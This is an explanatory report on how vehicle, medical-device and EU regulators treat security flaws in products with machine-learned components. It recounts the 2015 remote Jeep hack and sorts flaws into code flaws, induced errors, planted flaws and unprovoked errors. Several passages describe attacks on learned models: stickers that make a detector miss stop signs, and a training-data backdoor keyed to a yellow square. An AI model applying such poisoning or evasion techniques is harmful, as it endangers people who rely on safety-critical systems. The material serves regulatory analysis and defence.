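# Security as a safety property of AI-enabled products: how regulators should treat flaws in machine-learning components

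## How software makes safety and security overlap

Governments regulate cars, medical devices and industrial machines because these products can injure people. Most of them now run on software, many connect to a network, and a growing number use components trained on data instead of programmed by hand. An outsider who finds a weakness in the software can sometimes make the product do something dangerous. Regulators who have spent decades dealing with worn brakes and faulty wiring must therefore decide when a computer-security problem is also a safety problem, and what the manufacturer must then do.

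Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm, whatever the cause. This definition closely follows ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Every product carries some risk, so a "safe" product is one whose remaining risk society accepts. Security is the protection of a system against people who deliberately act on it without permission. A flaw is any property of a product that can lead to harm or misuse, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

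A safety defect is a flaw that the law treats as an unreasonable risk to safety and that the maker must remedy. A recall is the legal process by which the maker reports and remedies the defect, and the owner may not have to bring anything back. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, which covered 29.3 million vehicles in 2025. For about 4.4 million of them, the remedy was at least partly a wireless software update, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

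### Two professions

For most of the twentieth century, safety and security belonged to different professions. Safety engineers dealt with parts that wear out, chance and human error. They listed a design's hazards, estimated how likely and how severe each harm would be, and reduced the risk in an order that ISO/IEC still prescribes: remove the hazard from the design, fit a guard if that isn't possible, and rely on warning the user only as a last resort. Security engineers dealt with attackers. They asked what an attacker might want to reach and by which routes, and they tested a system by trying to break into it. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) argues that Chinese engineers need separate words for safety and security, where they now use one, and contrasts the evidence that each profession collects. Safety engineers gather failure rates and check that they have covered the hazards, while security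 engineers show that they have blocked the paths of attack and dealt with known vulnerabilities.

Probability means something different in safety and in security. Past bursts of brake hoses are a fair guide to future ones. An attacker picks the moment and the weakest point, and may do nothing for years before striking many cars in a day. In *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, a study for the European Commission, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017) judged that guarding against malice is much more complex than making a car survive a crash.

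Safety regulators emerged one industry at a time, usually after a scandal. The US Congress created NHTSA in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had forced car safety into public debate. In medicine, as Leverett and colleagues recount, device safety first drew attention after the Therac accidents of the 1980s, when software defects in a radiation machine injured or killed a number of patients. Nobody had attacked the machine, so safety engineers could still treat the defects as one more kind of error.

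Network connections blurred the division between safety and security by giving outsiders a way to reach moving parts. Zhao writes that an intrusion could make train brakes fail, industrial controls malfunction or a medical device give the wrong dose. Attackers can also get in through safety features such as remote diagnosis ports, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels. In an early medical case, the US Food and Drug Administration told hospitals in 2015 to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, a year after a researcher showed that someone could change its dose over Wi-Fi. Leverett and colleagues found the response striking because ordinary pump accidents had killed patients without leading to recalls.

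### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

Car regulators faced this question in 2015, when Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway from miles away, as Fortune (2015) reported. The driver, *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg, had volunteered.

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe getting into a car through its radio, which had its own cellular connection. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, explained in a chronology for NHTSA that a communications port had stayed open by mistake and accepted commands from unauthenticated senders. According to Valasek and Miller, the radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks, which carry messages between the controllers for the brakes, steering, transmission and door locks. To send messages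 to those controllers, they first had to replace the software on a second chip inside the radio.

*Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an account in which the two hackers cut the transmission while Greenberg was on the highway. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes, and the car slid into a ditch as he pumped the pedal. Many of their commands worked only below about 5 to 10 miles an hour. They were also hampered by a check that engineers had built in for irregular messages, which made the anti-lock brake controller switch off collision prevention when it received contradictory ones. Automatic parking, a convenience feature, helped them because it requires the steering to accept electronic commands.

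FCA US learned of the open port in January 2014 from a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. The company began closing the port on new 2015 models that July. In October 2014, Valasek and Miller began reporting their findings privately to the company, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. FCA US did not release a correction for older cars until 16 July 2015, when it issued one as a service bulletin and a download and classed it as a product improvement. The researchers' paper reached NHTSA on 20 July, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2015), a summary by its defects office. NHTSA asked for a safety recall on 21 July, the day *Wired* published its article. Two days later the company agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, and its cellular provider, Sprint, was closing the port from its side of the network.

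In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), an updated version of the legal filing for its recall, FCA US conceded that someone who manipulated the controls could expose people in or near the car to injury, but stated that it had not determined the vulnerability to be a defect under US law. Its chronology listed zero complaints and no known accident. Such a record is useful for judging a part that wears out, but it is poor evidence about an attack because the count can stay at zero until somebody decides to act. The company also stressed that the exploit had taken expert knowledge, a long time and physical access to a car. Those were requirements for developing the attack. Once Valasek and Miller had developed it, they could use it on vehicles anywhere in the United States without touching them.

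NHTSA replied on 24 July in a letter to the company, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015). It wrote that it did not agree with the statement and that the statement had "no force or effect" on the duty to complete the recall. The same day CERT/CC, a clearing house for computer vulnerabilities, published *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). The same open port therefore had both a recall number with the car-safety regulator and a vulnerability number in the security community's records.

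FCA US mailed owners a USB drive with the new software, and the remedy spread over two years. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the share of vehicles remedied at about three quarters by April 2016 and nearly 99 percent by July 2017. Average completion for US vehicle recalls issued from 2014 to 2024 ranged from about 61 to 73 percent, by NHTSA's figures. When the agency closed its inquiry in January 2016, it had examined 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners attributed to hacking or thought might be caused by it. Of these, 26 had arrived after the *Wired* article, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) confirmed none of them as an attack. Owners evidently cannot tell a hacked car from a faulty one, so their complaints are a poor way to detect attacks. The agency added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

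NHTSA soon generalized from the episode, announcing that it considers vulnerabilities in automated safety technology to be safety defects when they pose an unreasonable risk to safety (NHTSA, 2016). The statute allows that reading. In NHTSA's summary, it defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public against unreasonable risk of accidents that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, with no exception for accidents that an outsider triggers.

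### What learned components add

The Jeep had a familiar kind of flaw. Someone had left a port open, a tester found it, and a programmer could close it. Flaws in a learned component don't follow this pattern, because a learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a stop-sign detector, developers collect many road images and have people mark the signs in them. They then run a procedure that adjusts the component's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the marks. There can be millions of parameters, and nobody writes a rule about octagons or red paint. When the detector misses a sign, the error comes from all the parameters together rather than from any line of code.

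*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains that a component's training data are in effect its specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A model can also learn the wrong cue in training. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Mathematical proof is of little help because the available methods cover narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

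Testing gives only an estimate of how often a detector makes mistakes. If a road-sign detector finds all 3,000 signs in an independent test, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than about one sign in 1,000 (with no misses, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials). This bound applies only to signs like those in the test, in similar light and weather. It also assumes ordinary traffic, where nobody chooses signs to fool the detector. A detector that errs once in a million everyday encounters may err every time someone deliberately shows it a pattern that defeats it.

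### One stop sign, four kinds of flaw

A car approaches a junction. Its camera supplies images, a learned detector scores each image for the presence of a stop sign, and ordinary code triggers the brakes once the score passes a threshold. The car drives through without slowing down. This could have happened in four quite different ways.

A *code flaw* is an ordinary programming or configuration error, such as setting a threshold too high. Someone at the manufacturer or a supplier introduces the error, although an attacker may exploit it. Engineers can usually find it by reading the code or reproducing the failure. They then change the faulty line, send out an update and confirm that the failure no longer occurs. The Jeep's open port was a code flaw. Another would be a gap in the update system of the kind that Zhao imagines, where an intruder gets past the signature check and installs software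 that alters a perception threshold. The engineers' case that the car is safe might have been sound until the intruder installed that software.

Somebody may have put stickers on the sign. The code is as its developers intended and nobody has broken into the car, yet the score stays low. This is an *induced model error*, a wrong output that an attacker causes by shaping what a learned component perceives or reads. The National Academies note that stickers and similar changes have fooled vision systems outside the laboratory, though how well such tricks work against finished products is disputed. The car's logs may contain only a low score, so the best evidence is likely to be on the sign. Cleaning the sign fixes the problem at one junction, but every car with the same detector still has the weakness. The manufacturer can retrain the detector on altered signs or add a cross-check against a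 map. Either step makes an attack harder but doesn't prove that no other pattern would succeed.

A *planted model flaw* begins earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or the stored parameters. An insider might add pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square and mislabel them. The trained detector then finds ordinary stop signs as well as any other detector but fails when the square appears. Routine tests will miss this unless they include the square, so investigators have to check where the data came from, who could change them, and whether the stored parameters still match the version the developers approved. If the attacker altered only the stored parameters, the manufacturer can restore a clean copy. If the training data are bad, someone has to find the bad pictures, retrain the detector and show that it no longer reacts to the square.

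The detector may misread the sign because snow covers half of it or the sun is low behind it. This is an *unprovoked model error*, a wrong output in ordinary use with no attacker. The National Academies trace such errors to gaps in the training data, rare cases, misleading cues and mistakes by the people who labelled the images. Test drives and incident reports reveal the problem, more often as a rate of errors than as a single identifiable fault. The manufacturer can collect snowy pictures and retrain the model. It can also narrow the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the product should work, so that the system does not drive in snow. But the component that detects snow may itself be learned, in which case it will also make mistakes.

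These cases can be hard to tell apart from the car's camera images, because a splash of mud and a strip of tape may look almost the same. An attack requires someone to act on the system deliberately. When a car misses a sign that a teenager has sprayed with graffiti, the miss is an unprovoked model error if the teenager was not thinking of cars, but an induced error if the teenager hoped to cause a crash. An investigator with only the camera footage could not tell which kind of error occurred.

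A pedestrian on the crossing suffers the same injury in all four cases. If safety means freedom from unacceptable harm whatever the cause, there is a reason to give the manufacturer the same duties in each case. However, the Jeep recall relied on a fix that removed the vulnerability, and for a learned component the manufacturer may only be able to make failure less likely. Should the law treat the four cases alike because the harm is the same, or differently because the causes and possible remedies differ?

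## What vehicle and medical-device regulators require

Regulators can demand evidence that a product is safe before it is sold, or make the manufacturer fix problems afterwards. US car regulators act mostly after sale. UN and Chinese rules for cars, and US rules for medical devices, also require a check before sale. Because both sectors have their own rules, the European Union excluded them from its Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of connected products. All of these regimes can deal with a conventional flaw like the Jeep's open port, but they are much less clear about flaws in machine-learning components, such as a vision system that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it.

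### Defects in American cars

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no agency approves a vehicle model before sale. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated vehicle must drive. The main legal tool for flaws in learned components is therefore defect law, which applies whether or not a standard exists.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines a defect circularly, as including any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. Courts worked out most of what the term means in the 1970s, in cases about General Motors' wheels, carburettors and steering parts. NHTSA (2016) summarized their rulings in the final version of its enforcement bulletin on automated safety technology. The bulletin does not have the force of law.

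NHTSA can establish a defect from a component's failure record or from the cause of its failures. If nobody knows why a part fails, a significant number of failures in normal operation is enough. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and depends on how often comparable parts fail, how much the vehicle relies on the part and how badly a failure could hurt someone. Normal operation includes foreseeable neglect by the owner. If engineers know the cause, the agency need not count failures. NHTSA expressly applies this rule to software. Once the cause of a hazard is known, a defect exists even if the software has never failed on the road, so a vulnerability can be a defect before anyone exploits it.

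The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk. Usually the agency has to expect a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. The threshold is far lower for grave hazards, and some consequences, such as fire or loss of control, can make a defect safety-related however rarely they occur. In the carburettor case, where the defect could start an engine fire, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many. Courts have also treated a defect that is systematic and prevalent in a class of vehicles as an unreasonable risk unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This could matter a good deal for learned components, since every car with the same software version has the same parameters and will tend to make the same mistakes.

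The statute covers learned components because it applies to motor vehicle equipment, and NHTSA counts software, including the data used to operate a computer, as equipment. Trained parameters are such data, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that its stop-sign detector is exempt because it was trained rather than programmed by hand.

Defect law deals most easily with code flaws, whose cause engineers can usually identify. It also covers unprovoked model errors, because NHTSA can rely on the record of failures without explaining them. In one case with no attacker, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records Waymo's May 2026 recall of 3,791 automated driving systems that might drive into standing water. A planted model flaw has no record of failures until someone triggers it. But once investigators find the tampered training images, they know the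 cause, and the flaw looks much like a defective part from a supplier.

Induced model errors are harder to classify. The rulings on performance records concern failures in normal operation, and it is debatable whether that includes encountering a road sign that someone has altered with stickers. Courts have extended normal operation to cover careless owners, but here a third party causes the failure. It is also hard to rely on a known cause, because a researcher may show that a certain pattern defeats the detector nine times in ten without being able to say which parameters are responsible. NHTSA could reasonably treat the demonstration itself as knowledge of the cause, since anyone can repeat it. A manufacturer could reply that every learned detector has some pattern that defeats it, and that a weakness common to all such products is a limit of the technology rather than a defect. The bulletin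 does not settle this question.

### The passage on hackers that NHTSA left out

The bulletin came close to giving an answer. In a draft published for comment in April 2016, nine months after the Jeep recall, NHTSA (2016) listed five factors for deciding whether a cybersecurity vulnerability poses an unreasonable risk:

- how long ago someone discovered it
- how much expertise an attacker needs
- whether knowledge of the system is public or restricted
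- how wide the window of opportunity is
- whether the attack takes standard or highly specialized equipment

Security evaluators have long used a similar list to rate how hard an attack is, but they consider the time an attacker needs, while NHTSA considers the time since the vulnerability was discovered. It isn't clear whether more time since discovery should make a vulnerability more or less urgent. One that has been known for six months with no attack might seem less urgent, or it might be worse because more people have had time to learn of it.

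The draft also dealt with the lack of past attacks, which Fiat Chrysler had stressed in 2015. Confirmed incidents could strengthen the case for finding a defect, but NHTSA did not need them, because "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The agency might treat a vulnerability as a defect that required a recall if it was in an entry point such as Wi-Fi and gave remote access to braking, steering or acceleration.

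The final version includes none of this, so manufacturers lost a published method for judging how likely an attack is. Commenters had asked for more review of software and cybersecurity, so NHTSA limited the bulletin to automated safety technology and deferred the cybersecurity comments to later guidance. It also removed malicious attack from the draft's list of harms, leaving only fire and stalling. The agency said cybersecurity was still within its authority. It kept its general position that vulnerabilities can be safety defects, and its warning that failing to provide secure updates may itself be one.

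Applying the five factors to the stickers would have given a mixed result. Once someone has published a pattern that works, an attacker may need no expertise, only a printer and a few minutes at the roadside, which suggests an unreasonable risk. But the draft's example concerned access to the vehicle's critical systems, and the stickers give no such access. The car's detector makes the mistake, and its brakes work as designed. The draft also contained a sentence, based on a 1988 ruling, that failures must be attributable to the vehicle and not to the driver or the road conditions. A manufacturer could describe a doctored sign as a road condition. The final bulletin omits the sentence, but the omission does not change the ruling.

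NHTSA has since come closer to naming such attacks, but only in voluntary advice. Its cybersecurity best practices, updated in 2022, recommend that manufacturers consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and attempts to cause false detections by machine learning. The agency therefore regards induced model errors as a cybersecurity matter, but manufacturers can ignore the advice without breaking a rule.

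### Five working days

A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days, under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The period starts when the manufacturer or the agency determines that the defect is related to safety, not when an engineer first learns of the flaw. Fiat Chrysler had known of the Jeep's open port for about 18 months when it filed its report. The period has not yet begun for a manufacturer that is still investigating a weakness or regards it as a possible product improvement.

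This leaves more room for delay with learned components than with a flaw like an open port, which an engineer can readily confirm. If a detector misses one snowy sign in 50, the engineer has to decide whether that rate is a defect or just how well the detector performs, and the regulation sets no error rate above which the manufacturer must decide. NHTSA can end the delay by making the determination itself, if it knows about the problem.

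The contents of the report are also designed around mechanical parts. The manufacturer must describe the defect and, if applicable, its physical location. It must also explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it is not recalling, and estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles contain the defect. That percentage might be small for a bad batch of brake hoses, but it is presumably 100 for a detector whose parameters are identical in every car, even though each car will fail only in certain conditions. The required chronology of warranty claims and field reports is useful for unprovoked errors but may be empty for a vulnerability that only researchers have found.

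One NHTSA reporting rule suits learned components rather well, because carmakers often buy driver-assistance systems from suppliers and the same system can end up in several brands. If original equipment in the vehicles of more than one manufacturer has a safety defect, the equipment maker and each carmaker that installed it must report the defect to NHTSA. The agency would thus receive several reports of a planted flaw in a supplier's detector. Whoever collected or labelled the training pictures does not have to report unless that company also made the equipment.

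### Planned American driving tests

Federal officials intend to add standards that apply before a car reaches the road, but none is yet in force. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and that he hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The first step is a request for public comment. In a national strategy announced on 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation also promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

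Claims Journal reports that Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. NHTSA expects the tests to be objective and repeatable. Such tests would help with unprovoked errors. If cars keep failing to stop for school buses, for example, a track test with a school bus is a sensible remedy. The tests would help less with attacks, because a repeatable test has known conditions and an attacker looks for conditions that nobody tested. A car could pass every competency test even if a printed pattern can defeat its detector.

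### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

Many countries outside the United States, including Japan and the EU's members, use type approval, in which a government authority checks a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. They base many of these checks on shared UN regulations. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and Regulation 156, on software updates, have been in force since January 2021. The EU has applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

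Under Regulation 155, the authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers its procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers and responding to attacks. A certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks for each vehicle type, take measures against them and show that the measures work. Once the vehicles are on sale, it must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. A manufacturer can therefore fail the audit because it lacks adequate procedures for finding vulnerabilities, even if no one has found a specific one. US defect law contains no comparable requirement.

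An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and the manufacturer must add any other relevant risk. The list includes attacks on the company's servers, communication channels and update procedures, as well as manipulation of a vehicle's data and code. It clearly covers exploitable code flaws and tampering with a detector's stored parameters, which are vehicle data. Poisoned training data are less clearly covered because the tampering happens before the vehicle exists, but an authority has grounds to ask about them because manufacturers must manage risks from suppliers.

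The entry in Regulation 155 most relevant to model errors induced by an attacker covers manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. An authority could extend the entry to stickers on a road sign, since they also corrupt what a sensor collects. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the stickers leave every component untouched. Authorities could therefore disagree about whether the entry applies. The regulation does not cover errors that occur without an attacker, such as those caused by snow.

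Regulation 156 governs changes to software, whatever the reason for them. The manufacturer must keep records of which software is in which vehicle, check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing the update. It must also protect updates against tampering and make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state. These duties apply to retrained detectors and corrected code alike. They do not require anyone to retrain a detector, and apart from tampered updates, they address flaws only by controlling how fixes are delivered to vehicles.

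### UN rules on automated driving

Separate UN rules cover errors that occur without an attacker. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark in traffic situations such as another car cutting in. For cybersecurity, it requires compliance with Regulation 155.

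In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The manufacturer would also have to monitor the driving system's performance after sale. This method suits learned components better than a fixed list of tests, because the manufacturer has to explain what it doesn't know about a component as well as what it has measured.

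Safety and security have separate rules, just as they have long been separate professions. The security team handles cases that someone caused on purpose and the safety team handles the rest, but camera footage may not show intent. A manufacturer could therefore assess snow-covered signs in its safety file and hacked radios in its security file, but leave graffiti on signs out of both.

### China's mandatory standards

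China divides the subject much as the two UN regulations do, with one mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and another for software updates (GB 44496). Both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will extend to previously approved types on 1 January 2028.

GB 44495 also requires a management system and a risk assessment, but is more specific than Regulation 155 about what a laboratory should test in the vehicle. It sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and stored data. Under one of them, externally connected systems must not contain a serious vulnerability that a recognized car-industry database published more than six months earlier, unless the manufacturer has dealt with it. A tester can check the vehicle against the database.

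The check works because code flaws have database entries that give each flaw a number, list the affected versions and record when a fix appears. A detector's weakness to printed patterns seldom has an entry, and it would be hard to say when the manufacturer had "dealt with" it. GB 44495 is therefore clearer than Regulation 155 about known code flaws but no clearer about induced model errors, which it covers only if an assessor counts them among the risks. It covers altered parameters better, through its requirements on stored data and updates. GB 44496, like its UN counterpart, applies to a retrained model once the manufacturer decides to distribute it.

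### Cybersecurity law for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices of moderate or high risk before sale. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made cybersecurity part of that review for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit:

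- a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, with patches on a regular cycle and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the FDA's disclosure requirement as a sign of how far coordinated disclosure has moved from custom into law. The practice was optional for Fiat Chrysler when it dealt with Valasek and Miller, but a manufacturer must now adopt it to sell a connected infusion pump.

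All three requirements work well for code flaws. When someone finds a vulnerability in a widely used software library, a hospital or manufacturer can search the bill of materials to see which devices contain that library. The bill of materials will also list the library that runs a learned component, but the statute does not require it to describe the training data, which may contain a planted flaw. Section 524B refers to cybersecurity vulnerabilities in general and does not define them to exclude learned components. By interpretation, it therefore covers induced and planted flaws but not unprovoked errors.

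The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025 to explain section 524B, tells manufacturers how to produce the evidence. They should model the threats to the device, describe its security architecture and have testers try to break in. The guidance separates security risk assessment from the usual safety risk assessment because past data are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. Manufacturers should judge how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability, and then how that would affect a patient. This resembles the method that NHTSA drafted and dropped in 2016.

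FDA guidance from 2016 gives manufacturers an incentive to fix vulnerabilities quickly in devices already sold. If a vulnerability poses an uncontrolled risk to patients, the FDA does not intend to enforce the usual duty to report the correction, provided that the manufacturer knows of no serious injury or death, informs users within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days and takes part in an organization that shares information on threats. Manufacturers can meet these conditions only if a fix exists, and 60 days could be too short for a learned component that may take months to retrain and test again.

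### Three device recalls in 2026

Security flaws now lead to medical recalls. In November 2026, hospitals that use IntelePACS, Intelerad's system for storing and viewing medical images, learned of a vulnerability that lets attackers take over an administrator's session. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an intruder could alter or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. This could harm patients indirectly, because a doctor who relies on an altered scan may miss a disease or treat the wrong one.

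Earlier in the year the FDA had classified two similar recalls by GE HealthCare. One concerned the Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The FDA's notice warned that login credentials might be exposed on the workstation and could let an unauthorized person manipulate data (quoted in Radiology Business, *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*). The other recall covered only 24 CT scanners and involved a weakness in how a connected server checked its users. The FDA gave software design as the root cause (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*).

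All three are Class II recalls, the middle of the FDA's three classes, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where the probability of serious harm is remote. That definition is hard to apply to attacks because, according to the FDA's own cybersecurity guidance, nobody can estimate their probability from past data.

The weaknesses are also all familiar code flaws in logins and sessions. The IntelePACS recall shows that the FDA will treat a vulnerability as grounds for a recall, but it sets no precedent for a diagnostic model that an attacker fools with a doctored image. It does resemble Waymo's recall of a learned component, in that both companies limited use before they had a final repair. Yesil writes that Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches, and Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had a final remedy for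 flooded roads.

### What the FDA wants to know about a learned component

For devices that contain learned components, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what to submit and how to manage the device over its life. The draft comes closer than any of the vehicle rules to naming the different kinds of model flaw. Its cybersecurity section lists these AI-specific threats:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds in false or altered training data
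- model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model give a wrong answer
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker reconstructs information about the model from its answers
- data leakage, in which an attacker gets at sensitive data used for training or operation
- deliberate overfitting, which leaves a model tied too closely to its training data and easier to fool
- deliberate bias, which an attacker introduces by manipulating the data or the model
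- performance drift, in which an attacker shifts the data so that the model gets worse over time

The draft expressly covers both planted model flaws, which data poisoning produces, and induced ones, which model evasion produces. Bias, overfitting and drift can also arise without an attacker, and other parts of the draft deal with those cases. Under those parts, manufacturers should report how well the model performs for different groups of patients, explain its limits to users and, where appropriate, monitor its performance after sale. Unprovoked error is therefore part of the ordinary assessment of whether a medical device is safe and effective. An FDA reviewer can accept a model that misses some tumours if its benefits outweigh the risks and doctors know its limits.

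Guidance of this sort does not bind manufacturers even when final, and this is still a draft. It affects them in practice through the FDA's review, where a company that ignores model evasion may face questions that delay its product. American carmakers face no such review. The draft lists the threats and leaves manufacturers to propose and justify controls, but it does not set a level of resistance that a model must reach.

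### Approving changes before they happen

A learned component may need retraining several times during a device's life, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve specified future changes along with the original device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

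Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats and expects to retrain it with recordings from more hospitals. In its plan, the company has to describe the intended changes, explain how it will collect data and retrain and test the model, and assess the benefits and risks. The test protocol includes acceptance criteria, such as detecting at least as many irregular rhythms as the old version without raising more false alarms. If the new version meets the criteria, the company can release it without another submission. The plan does not cover a version that fails the criteria or a change that the plan does not describe. The device must also stay within its intended use.

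The plans suit unprovoked errors because manufacturers can often foresee the fixes in general terms, such as adding data from underrepresented patients or recalibrating for a new scanner. Attacks are harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance which pattern will work. A manufacturer could still get approval for a procedure, such as adding newly discovered attack patterns to the training data and checking that accuracy on ordinary patients does not fall. Without such a plan, the FDA may treat fixes to code and fixes to models differently. It does not usually require a new clearance for a patch that only strengthens cybersecurity and does not affect the device's performance. Retraining a model to resist an attack, however, is likely to change its outputs for ordinary patients too, so the manufacturer may need a new submission even if the purpose is security.

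### Coverage of the four kinds of flaw

In the table, "by interpretation" means a regulator could apply the rule to the flaw even though the text does not name it. The table omits the two update rules, Regulation 156 and GB 44496, because they govern how remedies reach vehicles.

| Regime | Code flaw | Induced model error | Planted model flaw | Unprovoked model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defect law | Clear | By interpretation | Clear once investigators trace it | Clear |
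| UN Regulation 155 | Clear if exploitable | By interpretation | Clear for altered parameters; by interpretation for training data | Missed |
| UN Regulation 157 | Clear | By interpretation, through Regulation 155 | As under Regulation 155 | Clear, for motorway lane keeping |
| China's GB 44495 | Clear if exploitable | By interpretation | Clear for altered parameters; by interpretation for training data | Missed |
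| Section 524B | Clear if exploitable | By interpretation | By interpretation | Missed |
| FDA review of AI-enabled devices | Clear | Named in draft guidance | Named in draft guidance | Clear |

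## What European Union product law requires

Outside the vehicle and medical sectors, five EU laws each cover part of the safety of AI-enabled products, and no single regulator decides whether a product is safe. A warehouse robot comes under four of these laws. The five start to apply on different dates, two of which fall within the next seven weeks.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
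| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products, where no more specific EU law covers the risk | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software that can connect to a device or network | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by defective products | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
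| Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI systems | From 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products |

The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation all require a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. For most products the manufacturer does the check itself. For riskier ones it must involve a notified body, an outside organization approved by a national government. The laws set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply.

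### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that type of product requires assessment by an outside body.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lives. On robustness, they must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the permitted methods. On cybersecurity, they must withstand attempts by unauthorized people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (usually the product's manufacturer) must take measures against these attacks:

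- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which tampers with pre-trained components that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, also known as model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its data

Article 15 thus covers all four kinds of flaw in binding law, while the FDA names attacks on models only in draft guidance. The article's robustness requirement covers errors caused by snow on a camera, and its cybersecurity requirement covers exploitable code flaws, printed patterns that fool the detector (induced model errors) and tampered training pictures (planted model flaws). Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Neither requirement includes a numerical limit, so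 the standards will have to set how many doctored images a detector may misread.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. The duty applies whether or not an attacker was involved. The provider must tell the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It must do so once it has established that the AI system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

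### What changed in July 2026

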